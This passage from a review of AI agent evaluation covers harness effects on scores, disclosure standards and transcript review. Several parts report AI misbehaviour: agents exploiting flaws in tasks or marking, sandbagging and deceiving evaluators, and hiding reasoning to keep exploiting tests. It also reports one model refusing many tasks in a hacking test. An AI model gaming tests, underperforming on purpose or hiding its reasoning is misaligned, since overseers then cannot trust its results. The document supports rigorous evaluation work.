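The figure of 7.8 depends heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare, and they do not present it as universal. They picked the three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were almost identical (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the variance across models was bound to be small. If they had replaced Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 20 points below GPT-5.4 in every harness, the average variance across models would have been about 86, nearly five times the variance across harnesses.

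The minimal harness was deliberately made poor, and excluding it lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. The harness still matters more than the model in this group, but by much less.

The six reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. If the three models were equally good, chance alone would reverse an average of 4.5 of the nine comparisons. Two of the six reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, which was one more solved task in 200 attempts. The reversals do show that a test of 100 tasks in a single harness cannot reliably rank models this close together.

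The ratio is 8.72 in one run and 6.76 in the other, so the result is fairly stable when the same agents repeat the same tasks, but it may not hold for other tasks. Agents also tended to run out of steps in the minimal harness, so a higher step limit might have narrowed the gap.

### Evidence for large effects

Larger collections of results also show substantial harness effects, though with less control over what else changed. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On two benchmarks, they compared a general-purpose harness with one built for the benchmark. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues report some very large gaps on that subset.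 For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the specialised harness and 34% with the general-purpose one.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that the effect of the harness depended on the model. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so an evaluator who used only one of them would have favoured one developer. They also cite a ninefold difference in cost on this test, with GPT-5 in SeeAct costing $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse costing $1,577, although their accuracy was only two points apart. Because both the model and the harness differ, this comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the difference in cost.

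Some harness effects come from mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results from one customer-service harness because it contained examples from the benchmark, which leaked test material to the agent. In another case, the benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find it, but the harness required a different answer format. Some models then lost accuracy because they wrote an explanation instead of leaving the answer blank.

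Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025) that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It concluded that the harness had the largest effect on overall performance on that benchmark, especially for weaker models. The two figures are the largest differences it found, so a typical change of harness probably matters less.

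Even the software interface the harness uses to call the model can affect scores. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point gap on a customer-service test between its own interface and a widely used standard one. An evaluator could easily mistake such a gap for a weakness of the model.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested whether stronger models depend less on the harness. GAIA's questions are meant for a general assistant and may require browsing the web or reading files. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: a simple loop called ReAct, a loop in which the model also plans and rates its own work, and a harness in which the model writes a full plan before acting. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness.

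| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap between harnesses shrank as Anthropic's models became more capable. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap, scoring 56% in its worst harness and 84% in its best. Stronger models therefore do not always depend less on the harness, although GPT-5.5 did well in all three harnesses.

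The 28-point gap may be an overestimate. A software fault interrupted many of the Anthropic runs, and the table leaves those runs out. If they count as failures, Opus 4.7's gap on the harder questions is 14 points. The fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, so leaving out the affected runs may have removed some of the more difficult questions. ReAct also had somewhat different tools from the other two harnesses, so comparisons with it reflect differences in both the tools and the loop. The gap between a best and a worst score cannot be negative, so chance alone would produce small gaps like GPT-5.5's.

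### Evidence for small effects

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that the harness can matter little. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long a human expert would need for them. It normally runs models in ReAct or in Triframe, a harness that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. Critics suspected that these general harnesses understated what models could do in commercial coding products, which developers had tuned for their own models.

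METR therefore tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples from its results and counted how often each harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

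Claude Code's results were still improving towards the end of its token budget, so METR repeated the test with four times as many tokens, but the result hardly changed. A more likely handicap is that companies design these products for use with a person who checks the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user.

These results cover only two models, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. METR also used the general GPT-5 model, although OpenAI had a specialised version that might have done better in Codex. METR thought using it was unlikely to more than double the time horizon, but a smaller increase could still be considerable.

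Two other studies that Starace cites weaken the case for large harness effects. Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 harnesses across eight benchmarks and found that changing the harness made exact scores hard to predict but kept the agents' ranking stable. Gringras (2026) analysed 62,808 results from safety tests and found small harness effects when the question format stayed the same.

The findings may differ because harness effects depend on what is being compared. Zhang and colleagues compared a deliberately basic harness with better ones, while METR compared commercial products with harnesses its own engineers had developed. Replacing a poor harness should help more than swapping one good harness for another. Similarly, changing the harness can easily reorder models with nearly equal scores, but it is less likely to reorder models whose scores are far apart.

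The tasks matter too, because a harness that helps on one benchmark may not help on another. Zhang and colleagues cite a gain of 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. METR found no measurable gain from the same combination, but it used a different test and a different comparison harness.

### When fewer tools work better

A larger set of tools can lower a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the success rate rose from 80% to 100%. The size of the gain is uncertain because Vercel was reporting on its own product and such round percentages could come from a handful of test questions.

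Removing tools might help because tool descriptions take up space in the context window, and each extra tool gives the model another chance to choose badly. A few general tools, such as a command line, may also replace many specialised ones. The improved harness in the three-model experiment showed agents fewer tools and raised every model's score, but it also changed several other features.

More tool calls do not guarantee better results either. On GAIA's harder questions, agents in Starace's ReAct harness averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against about 9 and 6 in the other two harnesses, and most models scored lower in ReAct. An evaluator making a ceiling claim should therefore try both a small and a large set of tools and report the better result. In a comparison, giving every model the longest possible list of tools may penalise models that choose poorly among them.

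### One harness or a grid

Evaluators who compare models can use one harness for all of them or test every model in several harnesses. Using one harness requires fewer runs and gives a clear ranking. With five models, 100 tasks and two attempts per task, testing in one harness takes 1,000 runs, while testing in three takes 3,000.

A ranking from a single harness holds only for that harness. In the experiment with three models, GPT-5.4 ranked first with the minimal harness and GLM-5.1 ranked first with the full harness. A shared harness suits some models better than others, as a shared opening book does with chess players. Testing with only one harness also cannot show how much a model would gain from a better one.

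Running each model with each harness, in a grid, shows how much each score depends on the harness and whether the ranking changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, the smallest useful grid has two models and two harnesses that differ in a way likely to affect scores, with the tasks, marking and stopping rules held fixed. The results should include the two variances, the interaction and the number of ranking reversals alongside the scores. Reversals need a margin of error because close scores will often change places by chance.

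The conclusions still apply only to the harnesses in the grid. Adding a very poor harness increases the variance, and adding several similar ones reduces it, so evaluators should choose harnesses that people might realistically use. They also have to check that each harness works with each model. METR, for example, rescored some runs because its scoring software had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks.

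The cost of a grid varies widely. The nine combinations in the three-model experiment cost about $216 for 1,800 attempts, which most research groups could afford. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark would cost about $20,000, and decided against it. For expensive tests, an evaluator could run all models in one harness and repeat only a sample of the tasks in a second harness. This would reveal a large dependence on the harness but could miss a smaller one.

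Epoch AI recommends leading commercial products such as Claude Code for claims about the most a model can do, but considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models. METR's results suggest that evaluators should not assume a commercial product will be the strongest option. Evaluators can instead try several harnesses on one set of tasks, choose the best one for each model, and measure its score on another set. If they use the same tasks for both steps, the best score will partly reflect luck, and repeated adjustments may fit the harness to those tasks.

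### Model and harness as one product

Developers often sell a model and its harness together, so some people object that separating them is artificial. They argue that customers use the combination and that a good harness is an achievement that deserves credit. SSDF rated chess programs with their own opening books for much the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes how people use agents. They reply that many readers take an agent's score as evidence about the model, and that a score for the model and harness together cannot show which was responsible. A company that plans to use a model in its own software will not get the gains that came from the developer's harness. A research group that credits the model with those gains may invest in training when a better harness would have been cheaper.

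This reply justifies separate tests for comparison claims, but the model's contribution is still not a fixed quantity. An agent needs some harness, and because models and harnesses interact, the gap between two models depends on which harness the evaluator picks. Separating the model's contribution from the harness's is hardest when a developer has trained the model for a particular harness, because a neutral harness may then hide abilities that every customer of the product gets.

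If the software allows it, an evaluator can include each developer's harness in the grid and run every model in all of them. A model's score in its own developer's harness supports claims about the product, while comparing models requires scores from the same harness. If a model leads only in its own developer's harness, the evaluator should attribute the lead to the combination of model and harness.

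## What evaluation reports disclose and what standards ask for

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports that named the same model but gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. They spent an afternoon reading the reports and the benchmark's repository and could not decide which score to cite. One evaluator had used the official harness and the other a custom one. The maintainers had since changed the official harness's version label, so the exact version used was hard to recover.

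### An audit of twelve papers

This experience led Moghadasi and Ghaderi to audit twelve well-known benchmark papers. They published the audit in May 2026. Eight of the papers introduce agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA. The other four introduce older static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs without acting in an environment. Each paper received 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) on up to five fields, and its overall score is the average of those field scores.

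| Field | What full marks require | Mean, agent papers | Mean, static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, marking software | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, content hash of the test environment | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Inference settings | How the model generated its answers and how many attempts it had | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or clock time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
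| Failures | Number of failures of each kind, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, money or time used to run the models on the test. The SWE-bench paper reported that training one of its models took 20 hours on four graphics processors, but gave no such figures for the evaluation itself. The AgentBench paper gave an approximate number of calls to the model, which the auditors did not accept as a substitute.

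None of the eight papers identified the exact version of its test environment by a content hash either, which is a code computed from the files that changes if any file changes. Several instead gave a version label, such as "latest", which the maintainers can later attach to different files. Someone who follows the same instructions a year later may then test an agent in a different environment without noticing.

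AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers, at 0.70, partly because it counted five kinds of outcome in each of its environments. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20.

The agent papers score lower on average than the static ones because they disclose less about the benchmark version, cost and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which applies only to agents, lowers the agent average. But that field's mean is above the agent average, so leaving it out would lower the average from 0.38 to 0.36.

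The gap in cost marks is partly due to inconsistent marking. MBPP, a static set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computation and carbon emissions of training, while SWE-bench got 0 even though it reported its training time. If MBPP had also got 0, the static average would have been 0.59. The marks for inference settings are inconsistent too. SWE-bench lost half a point for not naming the software that ran its open model, but AgentBench also left this out and lost nothing.

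One auditor scored each paper once, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three marks. Changing one mark by half a point moves the agent average by only about 0.01, so such disagreements would not change the overall result. The choice of papers is a greater limitation, because twelve famous papers are not a representative sample and the agent papers date from 2023 and 2024. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the project's repository.

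The audit also measured disclosure, which differs from quality because a careful experiment can be poorly written up. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions in the papers but no false statements, so they think software that records the conditions automatically would help more than stricter peer review. They supply a standard file format for such a record, and about 30 lines of code for each of two existing harnesses to save the record after every run.

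### What system cards add

Developers now publish many of the details missing from these papers. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives limits on actions and tokens, scores with and without tools, and the number of trials in which safeguards intervened. On these points it is more detailed than the typical agent paper in the audit.

However, a limit does not show how much an agent used. With a limit of a million tokens, one agent may finish after 50,000 while another uses nearly the full million. If the report gives only the limit, readers cannot tell that one run used far more tokens than the other.

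A detailed report from one developer also does not help readers compare results if other evaluators leave out those details. As described earlier, CAISI learned that other evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access only by reading their transcripts.

Readers sometimes need the scores from both before and after a correction. OpenAI gives the example of METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first put the model's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the marking. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. Readers given only one of these figures could not have seen how much the result depended on the reviewers' decisions.

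### Which standards are binding

Most guidance on reporting is voluntary. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement. Developers choose whether to sign the Code, but it is a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. The Code's safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, an appendix to this chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three things:

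- internal validity, meaning that the result reflects the model's performance rather than a flaw in the test;
- external validity, meaning that the result carries over to conditions outside the test;
- reproducibility, meaning that someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result.

A developer can hardly show that an evaluation is reproducible without recording the tools, harness and limits. But signatories report to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see less than the office does.

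In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers language models and agents, and its three parts deal with choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March. The guidance still appears to be a draft, since the NIST centre's news list showed no final version in early December 2026.

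NIST has meanwhile turned to other kinds of test. In November it released a draft on measuring uplift, the improvement in what people can do with help from AI. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The White House said in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement what conditions the tests would set.

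The international network has ten members, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document advises outside organisations that test developers' models. It does not cover agent tests, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to other guides, including NIST's draft, for the design of harnesses and closed test environments.

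Canada's innovation department, ISED, contributed a shorter guide, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, to a series by members of the network. The guide sets out minimum disclosures for all evaluators, from developers to independent researchers, and advises matching the amount of detail to the system's risk and possible impact.

The remaining documents are voluntary proposals. OpenAI hopes the recommendations in its playbook will inform national and international standards. STREAM, which researchers proposed in 2025, is a reporting standard for developers' tests of chemical and biological risk. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes the Harness Card, a form for describing the software around an agent, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi's file format serves a similar purpose. A benchmark's organisers could require any of these for entry to their leaderboard.

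### What the standards cover

The table compares what five of these documents cover.

| Document | Tools and harness | Budget | Memory between tasks | Answers found during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | Tool access, harness, reasoning setting, safeguards | Turns, tokens, attempts, clock time, cost, cost per success | Only as part of the harness | How evaluators checked for them and how confirmed cases affected the score |
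| International network's document | Prompts and all other settings; harness design left to other guides | Reasoning effort, number of trials | No separate item | Internet off unless essential; checks of transcripts |
| ISED's guide | Version, settings and prompts | Whether the result is for one attempt or many | No separate item | No separate item; some test data kept private |
| Harness Card | Tools, error handling, agent loop, delegation to helpers | Limits on steps and time | Persistent memory and cache policy | Network access, lists of allowed and blocked resources |
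| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's format | Harness version, prompt, tools, environment hash | Tokens, tool calls, clock time, cost | No item | No item |

Tools and budgets have the best coverage. Three of the five documents name tools explicitly, and OpenAI's playbook and Moghadasi and Ghaderi's format both include tokens and money. Reports need both because a model that uses more tokens can still cost less. In the Harness Card's experiment with three models, Kimi K2.6 used 60.4 million tokens in the minimal harness and cost $24.29, while GPT-5.4 used 18.9 million and cost $34.19. The Harness Card has no field for tokens or cost, although these figures were published separately.

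The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to name the company that ran the model and to compare early results with other published scores. Several companies may offer the same open model, but with different context limits or with its weights stored less precisely to save memory. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ask for the date of the run, because a developer can replace the model behind a name such as GPT-4o without changing the name.

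The network's document also says that evaluators should record which prompts and settings they tried and rejected while looking for a good set-up. Without this record, a reader cannot tell whether a high score came from the first set-up tried or the best of fifty. As a starting point, the document suggests using 70% to 80% of the test items to adjust the set-up and reporting the score on the remaining 20% to 30%.

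ISED asks evaluators to report the margin of error and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% range for that score is 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. This matters for a playbook like OpenAI's because outside evaluators test OpenAI's own models.

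### What the standards leave vague

Of the five documents in the table, only the Harness Card has an entry for persistent memory. An evaluator could fill it in with just "yes", but the most important facts are whether the agent's notes came from earlier tasks in the same test, who or what marked those tasks, and in which order the agent attempted them. The order matters because shuffling the tasks can turn a memory method's small gain into a loss, as Ye and colleagues found.

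None of the five specifies when to start counting tokens or time, so a report could satisfy all of them while leaving out computation done before the question arrived. For example, an evaluator could report the 660 tokens that LightMem used to answer each question without the almost 120,000 it used to prepare its notes. The Harness Card's items on delegation would show that an agent used helpers, but not how many tokens the helpers used.

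Standards cover the source of retrieved answers better, but mostly through general checks. OpenAI's playbook asks how evaluators looked for contamination, but not for a list of the tasks on which the agent opened a page with the answer, or for the score without those tasks. The international network tells evaluators to keep full logs, including what the model received from its environment. These logs would often show where an answer came from, but evaluators can keep them unpublished.

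Evaluators can also leave out information that a form requires. The Harness Card requires them to state whether the agent had network access. The accompanying completed example describes the full harness from the three-model experiment, including the step limit, the time limit and the method of summarising old steps, but does not mention network access. Neither does the longer specification of all three harnesses. Network access was one of the more important items on the card because the experiment used SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes are on the public web.

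*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a way to make such gaps easier to see. It divides an agent's performance among the model, the harness (which it calls the scaffold) and the "world", which includes the tools and information the system can reach. Under this proposal, reports describe the set-up under four headings: identity, policy, budget and trace.

The framework's test case is reports of AI systems solving open problems in mathematics. These results can depend heavily on who or what broke the problem into smaller steps, and on whether the system could use Lean, a program that checks proofs. Applying the template to public reports showed that information was missing about how much the model contributed and how much came from its surroundings. A proof that Lean has accepted is correct regardless of who chose the steps, but the missing information makes the reports weaker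 evidence about what the model could do with other tools or less guidance.

### Labels on a leaderboard

A leaderboard has little room for a long form, but it can label the most important differences. AstaBench, which supplies standard tools for its scientific tasks, gives each agent one of three labels based on its tools.

- "Standard" means that the agent used only the tools that the benchmark supplies.
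- "Custom interface" means that the agent's developer built different tools, but these tools reach the same resources under the same restrictions. In the literature tasks, for example, the agent still searches the same collection of papers with the same cut-off date.
- "Fully custom" means that the agent's tools go beyond those limits. An agent that searches its developer's own collection of papers belongs here.

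Suppose a fully custom agent scores ten points higher than a standard one on a literature task. The custom agent may be better at research, or it may have access to papers the other could not find. If it were labelled "custom interface" instead, the second explanation would be much less likely, because both agents would have searched the same collection. The developer's search tool might still be better than the standard one, so the comparison would be between agents with different tools, not between models.

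A second set of labels shows whether an agent's code and model weights are public, so readers know whether they could run the agent themselves and, for instance, replace its tools with the standard ones.

The labels are coarse. Two fully custom agents may share nothing except that neither used only the standard tools, so readers still need a description of each to compare them. AstaBench has to label each entry because it accepts agents that follow different rules, whereas CCRL doesn't need to because all the engines on a list play under one set of rules, printed at the top.

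Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest a more detailed version that any leaderboard could introduce without developers' agreement. Entrants would upload their score and a file describing the run. The leaderboard would check that the file was complete, show which fields each entrant had disclosed, and place entries with the same benchmark version and harness next to each other. Its organisers would not have to run any models. The check would catch a missing step limit but not a false one, because the software only tests whether each field contains the right type of value.

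### Reasons to withhold details

Tests of knowledge about biological weapons or cyberattacks may contain detailed questions and correct answers that could help people do harm, so evaluators cannot safely publish them. ISED recommends that evaluators instead explain how they made and checked the test, provide general data about its contents, and possibly include some invented examples. Readers can then judge roughly what the test covers, but they cannot check the real questions for mistakes.

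Publishing a test can also make it useless, because developers may train later models on it, on purpose or by accident. NIST launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 that prevents models from being exposed to the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will begin with models that process both images and text.

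ISED proposes a compromise in which evaluators publish part of a test and hold back the rest. If both parts are equally hard and a model does much better on the public part, contamination is a likely explanation. The held-back part has to be fairly large for this comparison to be informative. A model that answers 17 of 20 private questions correctly scores 85%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 95%, so a score of 93% on the public part would be weak evidence of contamination. ISED also warns that developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, so holding back only a small part does little to prevent contamination. Evaluators have not agreed on how much to withhold.

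Trade secrets are the third reason. A developer may have spent months improving its prompts and its harness's error handling, and competitors could copy a complete description. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* acknowledges that companies have strong incentives to set themselves apart through this software. OpenAI's list of recommended disclosures applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but it does not specify who should decide whether a concern is justified. If interpreted in developers' favor, this exception could cover almost any detail of a commercial harness.

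Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash of the system prompt in place of its text, which lets evaluators keep the prompt private without leaving the field blank. Readers can compare the hashes in two reports to check whether both runs used the same prompt. If the hashes differ, they don't show what changed, since editing a comma and adding a page of advice on solving the tasks would both produce a new hash.

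The objections are much weaker for the basic conditions of a test. Reporting that an agent could search the web, started with an empty memory and had a limit of three million tokens reveals no test questions and very little about how its harness works. Cost can be more sensitive. A criminal who reads that a model breaks into a certain kind of system for 50 dollars per success learns that the attack is affordable. But the people who defend such systems need the same figure, so an evaluator might give it to them and publish only a range.

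ISED recommends deciding separately what to disclose to each of three audiences. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations would get more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer would get the detailed findings it needs to fix problems. OpenAI already does something similar with outside evaluators. Since GPT-5, it has given METR and Apollo Research access to the records of its models' reasoning that they needed to judge whether a model was deceiving its evaluators or deliberately underperforming.

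Disclosure to a trusted reviewer is a good way to address concerns about security and trade secrets, and the reviewer may be able to confirm that a developer's description of a test is true. But readers who want to compare the score with another developer's need to know the conditions of both tests, which a reviewer who has promised confidentiality cannot share.

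## Checking that the stated conditions were followed

An evaluator can fill in every field of a disclosure form and still give readers a false picture of the test. Some entries may be untrue, and others may describe the settings correctly even though the agent did something else. In one set of hacking tests, UK AISI set every reasoning model's effort to "high", but two of the models hardly used their reasoning mode. Readers told only the setting would have wrongly assumed that all the models had reasoned at length.

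### How chess lists check their testers

SSDF's members tested programs at home, where nobody could watch them. In about 1995, SSDF said that trusting its results was "mostly a question of confidence". It accepted results only from members, most of whom it had known for years, and refused results from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. Testers had to keep written records. Every few weeks, the member who managed the list called them to collect results and suggest the next matches.

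Several people usually tested the same program, so the manager could compare their results. SSDF would have been suspicious if a chess computer from the 1980s had beaten Genius on a Pentium PC by 15 to 5, or if one tester's scores for a particular programmer's products were always low.

SSDF acknowledged that these comparisons could expose only large frauds. If a tester reported 13–7 instead of 10–10, nobody would notice, because chance often produces such a score between equal programs. In a rating based on 300 games, the three extra points would add about 7 Elo, well within the margin of error.

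CCRL also publishes its games, so anyone can replay them and check whether the engine chooses the same moves. The moves may differ even if the tester was honest, since an engine running on several processors does not always choose the same move in the same position. Readers also cannot tell from a list of moves how large the hash table was or whether pondering was off.

SSDF needed about ten original copies of each program it rated for its testers and could not afford them, so most programmers sent them free. Those programmers therefore chose the copies that SSDF tested.

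### The Fritz 5 dispute

This dependence led to a public quarrel in 1998, after Fritz 5, from the Hamburg company ChessBase, reached the top of SSDF's list. Since November 1994, SSDF had run some matches with an autoplayer, software that passes moves between two PCs. Other companies' autoplayer software was publicly available, but ChessBase supplied SSDF with its own and kept it secret, according to Weiner (1998), in *The Fritz 5 scandal*. Ossi Weiner was a commercial rival of ChessBase. He made several allegations:

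- The tested version differed from the one on sale. It refused to run with less than 64 MB of memory or without special opening books, called Powerbooks, which buyers did not normally receive with the program.
- Fritz used endgame databases, while rivals such as MChess Pro 7.1 and Shredder 2.0 did not.
- The autoplayer had access to the opponent's computer and could override some of its files. Weiner's example was that saving games no longer worked. He asked whether it could also affect learning or time controls.

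According to Weiner, ChessBase's supporters replied that SSDF had already made a similar exception in 1995, when it tested a DOS version of ChessGenius 4 although customers could buy only the Windows version. Weiner answered that SSDF had asked for the DOS version because no autoplayer worked with Windows programs at the time. He added that the engine and opening book were identical and the speed differed by less than 2%. His reply is a good answer to the charge of extra resources, but it confirms that SSDF had rated a version the public could not buy.

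The book and the memory were partly defensible under SSDF's published rules, which called for each program's tournament book and did not require equal memory. SSDF also estimated that using 64 MB instead of 32 MB would have made little difference. But the rules did not justify a secret autoplayer. Weiner alleged that ChessBase had put commercial pressure on SSDF, but he blamed ChessBase and thought SSDF's members had only wanted to be friendly.

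Weiner also quoted Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase, who had described about 400 games between Fritz and Genius 5 before the 1997 world championship in Paris. ChessBase had used them to find openings that suited Fritz. Weiner took this as evidence that the Powerbooks contained lines prepared against rivals. It shows that ChessBase could prepare such lines, but not that it put them in the book SSDF used.

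Weiner's main evidence was a gap of 80 to 100 points between Fritz's results with the autoplayer and its results in games that people had played by hand. In 134 manual games by Eric Hallsworth and readers of the magazine *Selective Search*, Fritz ranked fourth. SSDF once gave a margin of error of 57 points after 94 games, which implies about 48 after 134. Chance alone therefore probably does not explain the gap, but differences in hardware, opponents or opening books might.

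Enrique Irazoqui's games were a better test of the autoplayer, because he gave Fritz the Powerbooks and extra memory. Fritz scored slightly under 50% against strong opponents, but he had played only about 50 games, for which the margin of error would be nearly 80 rating points.

None of this could establish whether the autoplayer had interfered with Fritz's opponents. To find out, testers would have had to inspect the software or play a match with and without it, keeping the books, memory and computers the same. Weiner offered 3,000 marks, about $1,600, for an autoplayer that worked with all the leading programs, and promised to publish it free so that anyone could run the matches.

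### Records of an agent's run

Evaluators of agents can keep much more than a list of moves. For example, the table includes environment images, which are saved copies of the files and software an agent starts with.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The agent's messages, tool requests and results, including refusals and copied answers | Reasoning that the model did not write down or the developer withheld |
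| Network and tool logs | Sites and files that the agent opened, even if its messages do not mention them | Whether it used what it read; activity on servers outside the logged network |
| Fixed environment image | Leftover answers, missing files and software versions | Changes to live websites or to the model |
| Dated model version | Whether two reports name the same release | Unannounced changes to safeguards or servers |
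| Rescoring of saved runs | How much the score depends on the marking rule | What the agent would have done under other conditions |
| Independent rerun | Whether someone else gets a similar score under the stated conditions | Whether the first evaluator followed those conditions |

Logs are more trustworthy if the evaluator collects them outside the agent's environment, where the agent cannot edit them. A model's name and date may not be enough to identify what an evaluator tested. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had given it two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and one called "railfree".

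Evaluators can use saved records to answer questions that nobody thought of during the test. In August 2026, METR (2026) said that it had found no evidence of agents hacking outside organisations in an initial scan of its evaluations. Without saved records, METR would have had to run the evaluations again, and the agents might have behaved differently.

### What reviewers found in transcripts

UK AISI's hacking tests produced 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Reviewers first read a sample of failed runs. They then counted messages and tool calls in all the transcripts and searched for particular phrases. They also had a language model label the messages in some transcripts.

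One model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. It usually sent its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The success rate counted refusals as failures, just like attempts in which a model tried and got stuck. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had not attempted.

CAISI searched its own records and found the opposite problem, successes that came from copied solutions. Its staff have since contributed to a paper on building automated reviewers, with UK AISI and other evaluators. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how evaluators prepare the logs, design a scanner, test its accuracy and revise it. UK AISI and Meridian Labs have also released Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work.

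Many transcripts are longer than 10,000 words, so evaluators need automated review, but a scanner can miss exploits or flag honest work. UK AISI had not validated its scanner's labels, and the scanner read messages one at a time, without the tool calls or reasoning. Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved known fixes in 63% of its successful runs, but this figure also comes from a model's judgement. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that an auditor model reviewed 731 runs. Opus 4.8's score dropped in a closed harness, which supports Jain's general finding but cannot confirm the exact percentage.

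Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models wrote a rationale in 72% of the episodes where they exploited a test. A reviewer who searched only for a written rationale would have missed the other 28%. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training can make this worse, because a model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep exploiting tests.

### Marking the same runs differently

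If evaluators publish their saved runs, others can apply a different marking rule without paying to run the agent again. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, May 2026) argues that researchers should publish these records as well as scores. The paper examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found that none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the score.

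Masters and colleagues audited 51 entries, two of them from a single repository whose tests handled failures differently. The code dropped failures such as crashes without a visible count in 31 entries, included them in the score in 11, and logged them elsewhere in 9. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, gets the task wrong in 20 and crashes in 20. It scores 60% if crashes count as unsuccessful runs and 75% if the software drops them. The audit covered what the code does, so some teams that use it may still have reported their crashes separately.

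A similar choice affected two public results for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. One harness submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other submitted none for 4. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points if missing fixes counted as failures and 13.3 if they were excluded.

The effect was larger on τ-bench, a test of tool use. Changing the marking method moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method checked the final state of a database, and the others checked the agent's tool calls. The largest difference, 20.9 points, came from MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions. The same entries scored 34.2% if a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it meant winning gold. These are different standards of success, so neither figure is a mistake. On two simpler tests, changes to the marking software moved scores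 by one point or less.

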